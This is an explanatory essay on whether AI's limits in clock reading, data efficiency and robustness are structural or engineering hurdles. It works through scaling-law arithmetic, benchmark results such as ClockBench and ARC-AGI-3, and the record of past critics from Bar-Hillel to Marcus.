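# Whether AI's limits in perception, data and robustness are structural

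## What makes a limit structural

AI systems misread simple pictures, need far more data than a person does to learn a skill, and are vulnerable to attackers who design inputs to make them fail. Researchers disagree about whether these limits are structural. Some regard them as engineering hurdles, which shrink as developers add data and computation or refine existing methods. Others regard them as structural barriers, which remain however far a given kind of method is scaled or tuned. Forecasts of AI depend on who is right, because a structural barrier would stop progress until somebody found a different method, rather than only delaying it.

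Reading an analog clock is a small, well-studied case. In September 2025 Alek Safar released ClockBench, a test with 180 specially drawn clocks and 720 questions. Eleven vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, were tested on it. The best model read the clocks correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for five people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) later put the best model score at 50.1%, and it had risen to 66.7% by September 2026, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

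One explanation for the failure is a shortage of varied clock pictures. Photographs of watches mostly show ten past ten because sellers have long believed that this setting attracts buyers, according to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which consistently failed to read their computer-drawn clocks. After they trained it further on clocks showing many different times, it read new clocks of the same design with much smaller errors. If the shortage fully explains the failure, training on more varied pictures should fix it.

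The other explanation is that the models pick up patterns in the pictures and never learn how a clock works. The same researchers tried the newer GPT-4.1, whose average error on plain clocks was just under four minutes. When they redrew the hands thinner and with arrowheads, the error rose to 62 minutes, often because the model mistook the hour hand for the minute hand. Further training cut the error by 85% on plain clocks but by only 22% on the redrawn ones. Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025), in *Lost in Time*, also suspected a deeper problem than missing examples. Telling the time combines exact perception, arithmetic and logic, and they concluded that models had not yet mastered the combination. Fu and colleagues expected companies to fix clock reading soon, but doubted that adding examples case by case would work for everything else.

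### How a neural network learns

Both explanations depend on how these systems learn. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise. In each training step, the network receives an example and produces an output, and a second formula, the loss, measures how far that output is from the right answer. The training program then uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. The network gets its rule for reading clocks from this process rather than from a programmer, and it ends up with whatever rule lowered the loss on its training examples. If every clock in the training set has a thick hour hand, "the thick hand shows the hour" works perfectly well.

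Language models learn from text in the same way. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is low when the actual next token had a high probability.

Developers measure training computation in arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to produce the output (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out the corrections. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Scaling means increasing the parameters, data or computation without changing the method. To test whether scaling has helped, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. One is ClockBench,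 whose website, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, leaves open whether scaling existing methods will be enough to solve the benchmark.

### Four things the word can mean

A limit is structural in the strongest sense if it applies to every possible system. For example, no system can read the time from a photograph of a clock that cuts off the hands, or predict the flips of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run.

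A more modest claim is that no system built by a particular method could do the task, however large it is and however carefully it is tuned. Whether this is true depends on which method the speaker means. For reading clocks, the claim would be false of neural networks in general. In *It's About Time*, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021) built a network only for this task, trained it largely on synthetic clocks, and found that it could read real clocks in many styles.

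Many critics of current AI make a weaker claim than either of these. They hold that scaling alone will not overcome the limits, though a new idea might. The best known of them, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that scaling may be part of the solution but that reliable AI will probably need "genuinely new ideas". He could be right even if the new idea turned out to be another kind of neural network.

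Finally, people call a limit structural when the method could overcome it, but doing so would cost more than anyone will spend. Strictly, this is an engineering hurdle because it shrinks with scale, but it may look just like a barrier to a company deciding what to build.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a limit is structural. One example is drawing a clock that shows a requested time, the reverse of reading one. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) found that four image generators put both hands within 6° of the right place less than 1% of the time. Rewording the request did not help, and neither did further training on about 10,000 clock pictures with the time given in words. When they gave one generator the same pictures but supplied the angles of the hands as numbers,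 through a small added network, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks.

Suppose Ana and Ben both accept all of this. Ana calls the original limit structural, because more training of the old kind didn't change the score and only a new idea did. Ben calls it engineering, because a small add-on trained on two graphics processors repaired the old generator while its original parameters stayed frozen. More experiments on clocks wouldn't settle their disagreement, but specifying what each means by "the method" would. Ana means a generator steered by words, and Ben means neural networks that learn from examples.

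### The scaling law

The claims about scaling and about cost have a mathematical form. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's loss from its size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, proposed this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants. The researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found the values that best fit the results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

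E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling removes. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a predictor that knew the true odds of every next word would often give the actual word a low probability. A loss of 1.69 is what that predictor would have if it always faced about 5.4 equally likely tokens. The size term, A/N^a, is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Each term shrinks only when its own quantity grows, so enlarging the model doesn't reduce the data term, and this limits how far size can make up for missing data.

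Now suppose developers want to halve the data term. They have to multiply D by a factor k for which k^0.28 = 2, so k = 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 8 times the parameters (7.7, more exactly). Computation grows with N times D, so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much of it. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Computation |
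|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1 |
| Both terms halved | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 0.042 | 0.082 | 1.81 | 91 |
| Both halved again | 4.1 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.021 | 0.041 | 1.75 | 8,300 |

"Scaling still works" and "returns are diminishing" are both true of every row in the table, because they describe the same curve. If a laboratory multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E falls by the same percentage every year. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which looks as though it could continue forever. On a linear scale of dollars, progress seems almost to stop, because the first halving costs 91 units and the second 8,300.

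The floor under the curve, E, is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a fit and nobody has measured it directly. The usual procedure, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out, starts a search for the five constants from each of 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart, fitted the formula again, and got E = 1.82, with exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. They found that the original search had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, halving either term takes about 7 times as much size or data, so progress takes less scaling than the table suggests. But the floor is also higher, so the loss of 1.75 in the last row can't be reached at any scale.

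Other fits vary even more. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports values for A of 239 and 4.26 million on the same Wikipedia text, from two experimental designs. The same caution applies to any ceiling estimated from a fitted curve, including the predicted ceiling on robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each of them within a fixed limit.

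The exponents depend on the training method. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future training approaches should try to raise them. With a data exponent of 0.5, halving the data term would take 4 times the data instead of 12. Something similar has happened before. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, describes small experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that computation, so it was improving faster with scale than the LSTM.

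This means that what is "too expensive" can change over time. The same Epoch AI essay estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, mostly through better data and algorithms, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, a 91-fold increase in computation would be offset in about two years. At twofold a year, it would take six and a half. The essay calls its evidence shoddy, and some of the measured gains may appear only at large scale, so neither figure deserves much weight on its own. Training is also only part of the cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers deliberately train small models on far more because small models are cheaper to run.

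### Four tests, and how each can mislead

The most direct evidence for a barrier is a measured plateau, where developers scale a method up and its score doesn't improve, but plateaus can end. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring of 2026 (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In November, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models.

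A plateau may also affect only one way of improving models. On an older ClockBench leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%, while the version of the same size without long reasoning scored 39.4%. Anyone who looked only at reasoning time would have seen no progress in a year when the best score on the benchmark rose fivefold. Marcus collected remarks from late 2024 by investors and executives who thought that models were reaching a ceiling. They may well have been right about simply adding data and computation, but their remarks were a poor guide to what models would do next, because developers had begun to scale the time a model spends reasoning before it answers.

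A proof is stronger than any run of experiments because it covers systems nobody has built. For example, it is proven that no predictor can have a lower average loss than the entropy of text, the quantity that E is meant to estimate. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and overlooking them misleads people. The theorem that a single-layer perceptron, an early neural network, cannot compute certain simple functions is correct, but it does not apply to networks with more layers. Even the entropy limit holds only for a stated body of text and a stated amount of preceding context, since a predictor that sees more of a document can guess better what comes next. It also applies only to predicting text, so it does not imply a minimum error rate on other tasks, such as reading clocks.

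Researchers can also write a new test and see whether the failure recurs. If a model has only learned the old questions or close variants, its score should drop sharply on new ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks but 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which looks like such a drop. But the benchmarks' designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so a low score at launch partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. ARC-AGI-3 also requires long exploration, so it is as much a test of a different skill as a new test of the old one.

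A cleaner test keeps the skill fixed and changes only the surface, as Fu and colleagues did with the clock hands. Güzelant and colleagues ran a similar test by accident in 2026, when they used both GPT-5.6 and the specialised clock-reading network from 2021 to check the clocks their generator drew. On quarter hours, the generator scored 72% with GPT-5.6 and 78% with the specialised network. At less usual times, it still scored 78% with the specialised network but only 51% with GPT-5.6. The score from GPT-5.6 probably fell because it misread the clocks, not because they were drawn worse.

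The last test is whether people can do the task. A human brain is a physical system, and it learns to read clocks, so no law of logic or physics forbids the task. This rules out the strongest meaning of "structural" for clock reading and for anything else people can do. It does not rule out the other three meanings, because a brain differs from a neural network in its design and in its experience of the world, and people's success doesn't show what the machine's method can achieve or what resources it would need.

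Comparisons with people also depend on how the people were tested. ClockBench's human score came from five people, and for some tests nobody has checked whether people can do the task as set. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) shows why that check matters. In its test of spatial reasoning, given purely in words, models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters all failed at the same level of difficulty. Native speakers of all eight languages in the study also scored 0% at that level, so the plateau across a nineteenfold range of size isn't good evidence of a barrier specific to language models. The researchers attribute the failure to the strain of holding a scene in memory as words, which would make it a limit of the format for both people and models.

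## Earlier limits of AI and what became of them

Critics have claimed that AI has limits since at least 1960. The best-known are Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on translation, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on early neural networks, James Lighthill on search, Hubert Dreyfus on rules, and Gary Marcus on deep learning. They were mostly right about the methods of their day. When they were wrong, it was usually because they applied the same conclusions to methods that nobody had yet made to work.

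### Translation and "the box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, argued in 1960 that computers could not produce high-quality translations without human help. His example was a story in which a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers see at once that "pen" means a playpen because they know a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. Grammar doesn't settle which meaning is right, so a program would need an encyclopedia of everyday facts, and he thought the idea of supplying one too fanciful to discuss.

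The claim covers every imaginable program, but the argument for it applies only to programs whose knowledge somebody has to write down. The argument held up well for those programs. Translation improved when researchers stopped writing the knowledge down and, from about 1990, built systems that estimated which words and phrases correspond from millions of translated sentences. By the early 2010s such systems could translate most passages at least understandably, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh noted in *AI prediction case study 2*. But the systems relied mainly on word patterns and still had trouble with sentences like Bar-Hillel's. The large language models of the early 2020s handle such sentences because a network that learns to predict enough text also learns a good deal about boxes and pens. The limit lasted about sixty years, and overcoming it took a new method and then a great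 deal of scaling. Translation is still weaker for languages with little written text.

### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In 1969 Minsky and Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the 1950s. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, t, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, it outputs 1 exactly when

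w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Suppose some weights and threshold computed it. Each of the four possible inputs would then impose a condition:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, and so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights work, regardless of the training data or the speed of the computer.

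Two layers are enough to compute XOR. One unit, h₁, outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and another, h₂, outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. A final unit outputs 1 when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (at least one) | h₂ (both) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's theorems went beyond this small case to perceptrons with a first layer of fixed detectors, each covering part of a picture, and a single weighted vote at the end. To tell whether the number of black pixels is odd, such a machine needs at least one detector that covers every pixel. Adding more detectors that cover only some of the pixels doesn't help, so the barrier is structural in the strict sense.

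The theorems do not cover networks that learn in several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic hunch about those, which Marcus calls unduly pessimistic in hindsight in his Nautilus magazine essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He writes that enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade and that Rosenblatt lost some of his funding. Yet Minsky had known for years that networks in general have no such limit. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974), the AI pioneer John McCarthy recalled that Minsky's 1954 dissertation had shown that almost any proposed model of a neuron can serve as a building block for any computation.

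Researchers lacked a good way to find the weights. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change to a weight usually changes nothing, and calculus can't be used to work out which way to adjust it. In 1986, seventeen years after the book, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks of smooth units could learn useful inner layers by gradient descent, and exclusive-or was among their examples. Practical success took longer. In the roboticist Rodney Brooks's timeline, about twenty more years passed between the successful use of this training method in image-reading networks and the breakthrough of large networks in 2012. The theorem remains true, and a single-layer perceptron still can't compute exclusive-or.

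### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university science, commissioned a survey of AI from Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field. He spent two months on it. In his 1973 report, reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, he wrote that one general cause of the field's disappointments was researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

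In chess, a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means considering about 35^d positions. A computer ten times as fast can look only about 0.65 of a move further ahead (log 10 / log 35), and one a thousand times as fast can look less than two moves further. Lighthill thought that the same exponential growth would defeat any program that had to combine facts from a large store of knowledge.

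He wrote that computer recognition of handwriting seemed "completely out of reach" and that programs could learn to recognize spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. He said chess programs played like county club players, and that any intelligence they showed came from the people who had written their rules for judging positions. He also reported a general view that the 20th century was unlikely to produce highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and he declined to speculate beyond 2000.

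McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. One heuristic lets a chess program skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions examined when looking d moves ahead from 35^d to about 35^(d/2), so the same computer can search twice as deep. McCarthy admitted that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. But Lighthill's argument applied most strongly to unguided search, which the field was already leaving.

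McCarthy wrongly expected that master-level chess would require programs that could recognize patterns and break a position into smaller problems, not just better versions of the existing search. The chess machine Belle reached master level in 1983 largely through fast, specialised hardware, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with far more search and an evaluation formula designed by people. McCarthy also mentioned a £250 bet that a program would be able to beat the chess master David Levy by 1978. He lost the bet when Levy beat that year's best program.

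Machine learning overcame other limits on Lighthill's list. In the 1990s banks began to use neural networks to read handwritten cheques. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself, with no human evaluation formula. General systems that draw on a large body of knowledge arrived with the language models of the early 2020s, so Lighthill's forecast of their timing was correct. The combinatorial explosion still makes exhaustive search hopeless on large problems, but programs can avoid most of it by learning which lines to examine.

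According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, the Lighthill report badly damaged the field in Britain, where basic AI research soon lost most of its funding. The report's independence is also questionable. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. That helps explain why he saw slow progress on general intelligence as a reason to stop funding it.

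### Dreyfus on rules and skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded its argument in *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener understands an ambiguous sentence correctly without running through the alternatives. Dreyfus thought rules couldn't replace this ability, because applying a rule to a real situation takes judgment about what is relevant. If that judgment also followed a rule, applying that rule would take another rule, and so on without end.

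Dreyfus concluded that little more could be done toward intelligence with digital computers, and that researchers should eventually think about machines that were not digital. His premises did not support so broad a conclusion. A neural network on a digital computer follows exact arithmetic rules, but nobody has to write rules for recognizing a face or interpreting a sentence. The regress of rules that need further rules ends at the weights learned in training. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about programs built from explicit rules, but wrong to extend the conclusion to all digital machines. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand and never produced the general understanding its founder had hoped for. Other programs did progress, though slowly. One beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, but none beat the world champion until 1997, and programs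 did not handle everyday ambiguity well until about 55 years after his first paper.

Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus had often been right in 1965, and for the right reasons, but that he had spoiled his case by pushing it to extremes. A reader of their assessment objected that Dreyfus answers "never" to every question about what machines will do, so his successes are no more informative than a stopped clock. That is a fair objection to his record of predictions, but it doesn't apply to his explanation of why the programs of the 1960s would fail, which could be checked separately and turned out to be good.

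### Marcus and the wall

By 2018, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, dominated image and speech recognition. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten of its weaknesses and concluded that other techniques were needed alongside it. He saw many of these weaknesses as versions of one fault: networks do well between their training examples but badly outside the region those examples cover.

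His own experiments from 1997 had isolated the fault. He trained small networks to copy a number, written in binary digits, from input to output, and he used only even numbers. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14. Adding units and layers didn't help. The training rule changes each connection in proportion to the signal arriving along it, and the last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the connections from that digit never changed. The network also learned to output 0 as the last digit every time. Like exclusive-or, this was a real barrier for one arrangement of units. Scaling can't repair that design as long as the training numbers stay even, but a network that applies the same connections at every position, as image-reading networks do, can apply what it learned from the other digits to the last one.

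The ten items have fared very differently since then.

| Weakness listed in 2018 | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data and can't learn from a definition | Models use a newly defined word at once, but still train on trillions of tokens | Half overcome |
| Learns shallowly and transfers poorly | Scores on unfamiliar games have soared, though small changes to familiar pictures can still mislead models | Much reduced |
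| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Models write long programs and formal proofs, which are nested throughout | Overcome in practice |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Models handle Marcus's short examples; he still disputes their grasp of long material | Mostly overcome |
| Lacks transparency | Researchers can trace parts of a model's computation but can't fully explain most answers | Stands |
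| Doesn't integrate prior knowledge | Models absorb vast background knowledge from text, though not as explicit laws | Mostly overcome |
| Can't inherently tell causes from correlations | Models answer many causal questions; researchers disagree about what lies behind the answers | Disputed |
| Presumes a stable world | Models can look up new facts, but their training still ends at a fixed date | Partly stands |
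| Gives answers that can't be fully trusted | Models still invent facts, and attackers can still fool them | Stands |
| Is hard to engineer with | Companies build large products on models without guarantees for new situations | Partly stands |

Of Marcus's claims, those about common sense have held up worst. He asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes and whether a polyester shirt would make a salad, and wrote of such open-ended problems, "No training set will tell us that." The training set of a language model, which includes much of the public web, turned out to be enough for questions of this kind. He also made up the word "schmister", for a sister aged between 10 and 21, to show that people can learn a concept from a single sentence. Language models have been able to use invented words from a one-sentence definition since about 2020. Marcus had himself recommended part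 of the remedy, unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels. Language models learn this way when they are trained to predict the next token.

His criticisms about trust, transparency and guarantees have held up best. They concern how often a system fails and whether anyone can tell in advance, which can't be settled by a higher average score. Some of his other claims are also hard to refute because they are qualified by words such as "inherently" and "natural", and a model's behavior can't show whether it represents causes or hierarchy in the way he had in mind.

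In his 2022 essay, Marcus turned his criticism from deep learning to scaling. He argued that scaling laws measure word prediction rather than comprehension, and that they might stop holding. He gave examples of GPT-3's errors, such as a story in which it declared a person dead after they drank cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice. He also cited a contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a program of hand-written symbolic rules had beaten the best neural networks three to one. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules, often called neurosymbolic systems.

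Marcus has graded his own claims several times, generously. In 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he marked most of the claims in his earlier essay "still true" and said he would change little beyond updating the examples and slightly softening the title. Many of those claims are that AI is still far from some goal, and such a claim stays true however much AI improves, until it reaches the goal. In early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he conceded that the essay hadn't anticipated how well OpenAI's research tool Deep Research might work. He added that the new reasoning models supported his view, because they showed that scaling alone had not been enough. At the end of 2025, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for the year as correct.

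Concrete tasks make a better test. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not reach general intelligence by 2029 and proposed five tasks as the test. Wadhwa backed the bet, and their article (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022) lists the tasks, which include cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. A list of ten tasks from Marcus and Brundage (2024) repeats the coding task and adds Pulitzer-caliber books and Nobel-caliber discoveries "with little or no human involvement". In September 2026, Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* put the number solved at "approximately zero".

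Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library declared full confidence in it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that it had taken months of human guidance and compared it to Deep Blue, whose success didn't carry over to much else. Singal reports that Alpöge gave Claude more credit than himself. Because of his part, the proof doesn't meet the list's condition about human involvement, but a system that can do most of the work on such a problem is hard to reconcile with the idea of a wall.

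Marcus has a better point about Lean. It is a symbolic checker that identifies with certainty which of the network's attempts fail, and few other fields have anything like it. Its role fits his case for hybrids, as does a Tufts University experiment he reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving stacked pieces. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model. The hybrid also solved a four-block version it had not seen before 78% of the time, while the neural models never did.

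### Promises that failed in the other direction

Optimists have a poor record as well, especially on dates. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast took forty years to come true. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than sixty years later, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, as reported in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

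In 1966 Papert, the co-author of *Perceptrons*, planned a summer project for MIT students to build a significant part of a visual system that would eventually name the objects in front of a camera. Computers could reliably name everyday objects in photographs only after 2012, using descendants of the networks he had doubted. In 1972 scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines surpassing people were possible by 2000. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Six years later, according to the Nautilus essay, no radiologist had lost a job to it. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Several of his dates for driverless cars had already passed by then.

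McCarthy wrote that the early forecasts came from people who had invented a general scheme that seemed able to handle any problem once it had the right knowledge. This happens now and then, he said, and the inventors go on to predict what computers will achieve by certain dates. The dates would be reasonable if the scheme worked as they believed. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, which Simon had helped to create. These optimists took the early success of one method as a sign that it would have no limits. Critics made the opposite mistake when they took the failure of one method for a limit on all methods.

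### The argument from past limits

Many people draw a simple lesson from this history, and Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computation tend to win, rests partly on the same cases. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts declared certain limits on what AI could do.
2. AI later overcame those limits.
3. The limits that people point to today are like the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
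4. So AI will probably overcome today's limits too.

The second premise is only partly true, even for the famous cases. Several of Marcus's ten items still stand, and Lighthill's forecast for the 20th century came true. The term "AI" also covers different methods at different times. Hand-written grammars never handled the box in the pen, single-layer perceptrons never computed exclusive-or, and exhaustive search never overcame the combinatorial explosion. Researchers got past these limits mostly by changing the method, with chess as the main exception. The record therefore gives some support to the belief that somebody will find a way past today's limits, but much less to the belief that scaling current models will do it.

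Selective memory makes AI's record of overcoming declared limits look better than it is. A prediction that AI will never do something makes a better story if it turns out to be wrong, so people are more likely to remember it. Suppose critics declared 100 limits and AI overcame half of them. If people are nine times as likely to remember the limits AI overcame, then 90% of the limits they remember will be ones it overcame. Nobody has compiled a complete list of declared limits, so the true proportion is unknown.

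The cases also overlap. Bar-Hillel's limit, most of Dreyfus's, and the common-sense part of Marcus's were all overcome by one development, large neural networks that learn from text, and those networks depend on the answer to *Perceptrons*. This overlap affects any estimate of whether the next limit will fall. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if n out of n limits have fallen, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If all five limits count as having fallen, that gives 6/7, or about 86%. Counting the neural networks as one success and chess as another gives 3/4. Neither figure is reliable, because the rule assumes cases drawn at random, but the difference between them shows how much the argument depends on how the cases are counted.

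Conclusions about this history depend just as much on what AI's progress is compared with. AI has overcome many of its declared limits, but it missed most of the dates promised for its advances. This record is consistent with AI doing most of what its critics ruled out, decades after its enthusiasts expected it.

How long the limits lasted is therefore as important as whether they fell. Some of the end dates below are judgment calls.

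| Limit | Declared | Overcome | Years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating "the box was in the pen" | 1960 | about 2020 | 60 | New method, then scale |
| Training a network to compute exclusive-or | 1969 | 1986 | 17 | New method |
| Reading handwriting | 1972 | mid-1990s | 23 | New method |
| Beating the best chess players | 1972 | 1997 | 25 | Faster and better search |
| General systems with broad knowledge | 1972 | early 2020s | 50 | New method, then scale |
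| Answering common-sense questions | 2018 | about 2023 | 5 | Mostly scale |

The median limit in the table lasted 24 years, and the table leaves out every limit that still stands, so the typical limit probably lasts longer. Recent entries will always look quick, because anything that people declared out of reach in 2018 and AI achieved by 2026 must have lasted eight years or less. The short last row is therefore weak evidence that limits now fall faster. Tests that set their target in advance give better evidence of speed. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, its co-creator François Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score then rose from below 1% to about 70% within the year.

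The third premise, that today's limits resemble the old ones, has to be checked limit by limit. A chess position or an ambiguous sentence doesn't get harder because a machine has learned to handle it, but an attacker who wants a model to fail can study each new defense and change tactics. Developers also overcame some of the old limits by training models on ever more text that people had already written, and that supply may run short.

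## Visual tasks that children solve and models fail

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that people see and move without noticing the effort because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard even when it takes little computation.

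Vision-language models show a similar pattern. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them on ten kinds of picture puzzle, such as reading clocks, following tangled lines and counting the legs of a five-legged cat. The best model, GPT-5, scored 67 out of 100, while three children aged six and seven averaged 95. This gap probably comes from the way the models take in pictures. Evolution can't explain it, because the models learned both reasoning and sight from data.

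### From pixels to words

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. In the usual design, software cuts the grid into square patches. A picture 224 pixels wide and high gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A neural network called the image encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch of brown fur next to an ear comes to represent part of a dog. A second, smaller network converts these vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and the question as one sequence and writes its answer token by token.

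At each step, the model assigns a weight to every vector in the sequence and uses the weighted average. The weights can change between steps, so the model can use information first from the left of the picture and then from the right. But it can't recover anything the encoder left out.

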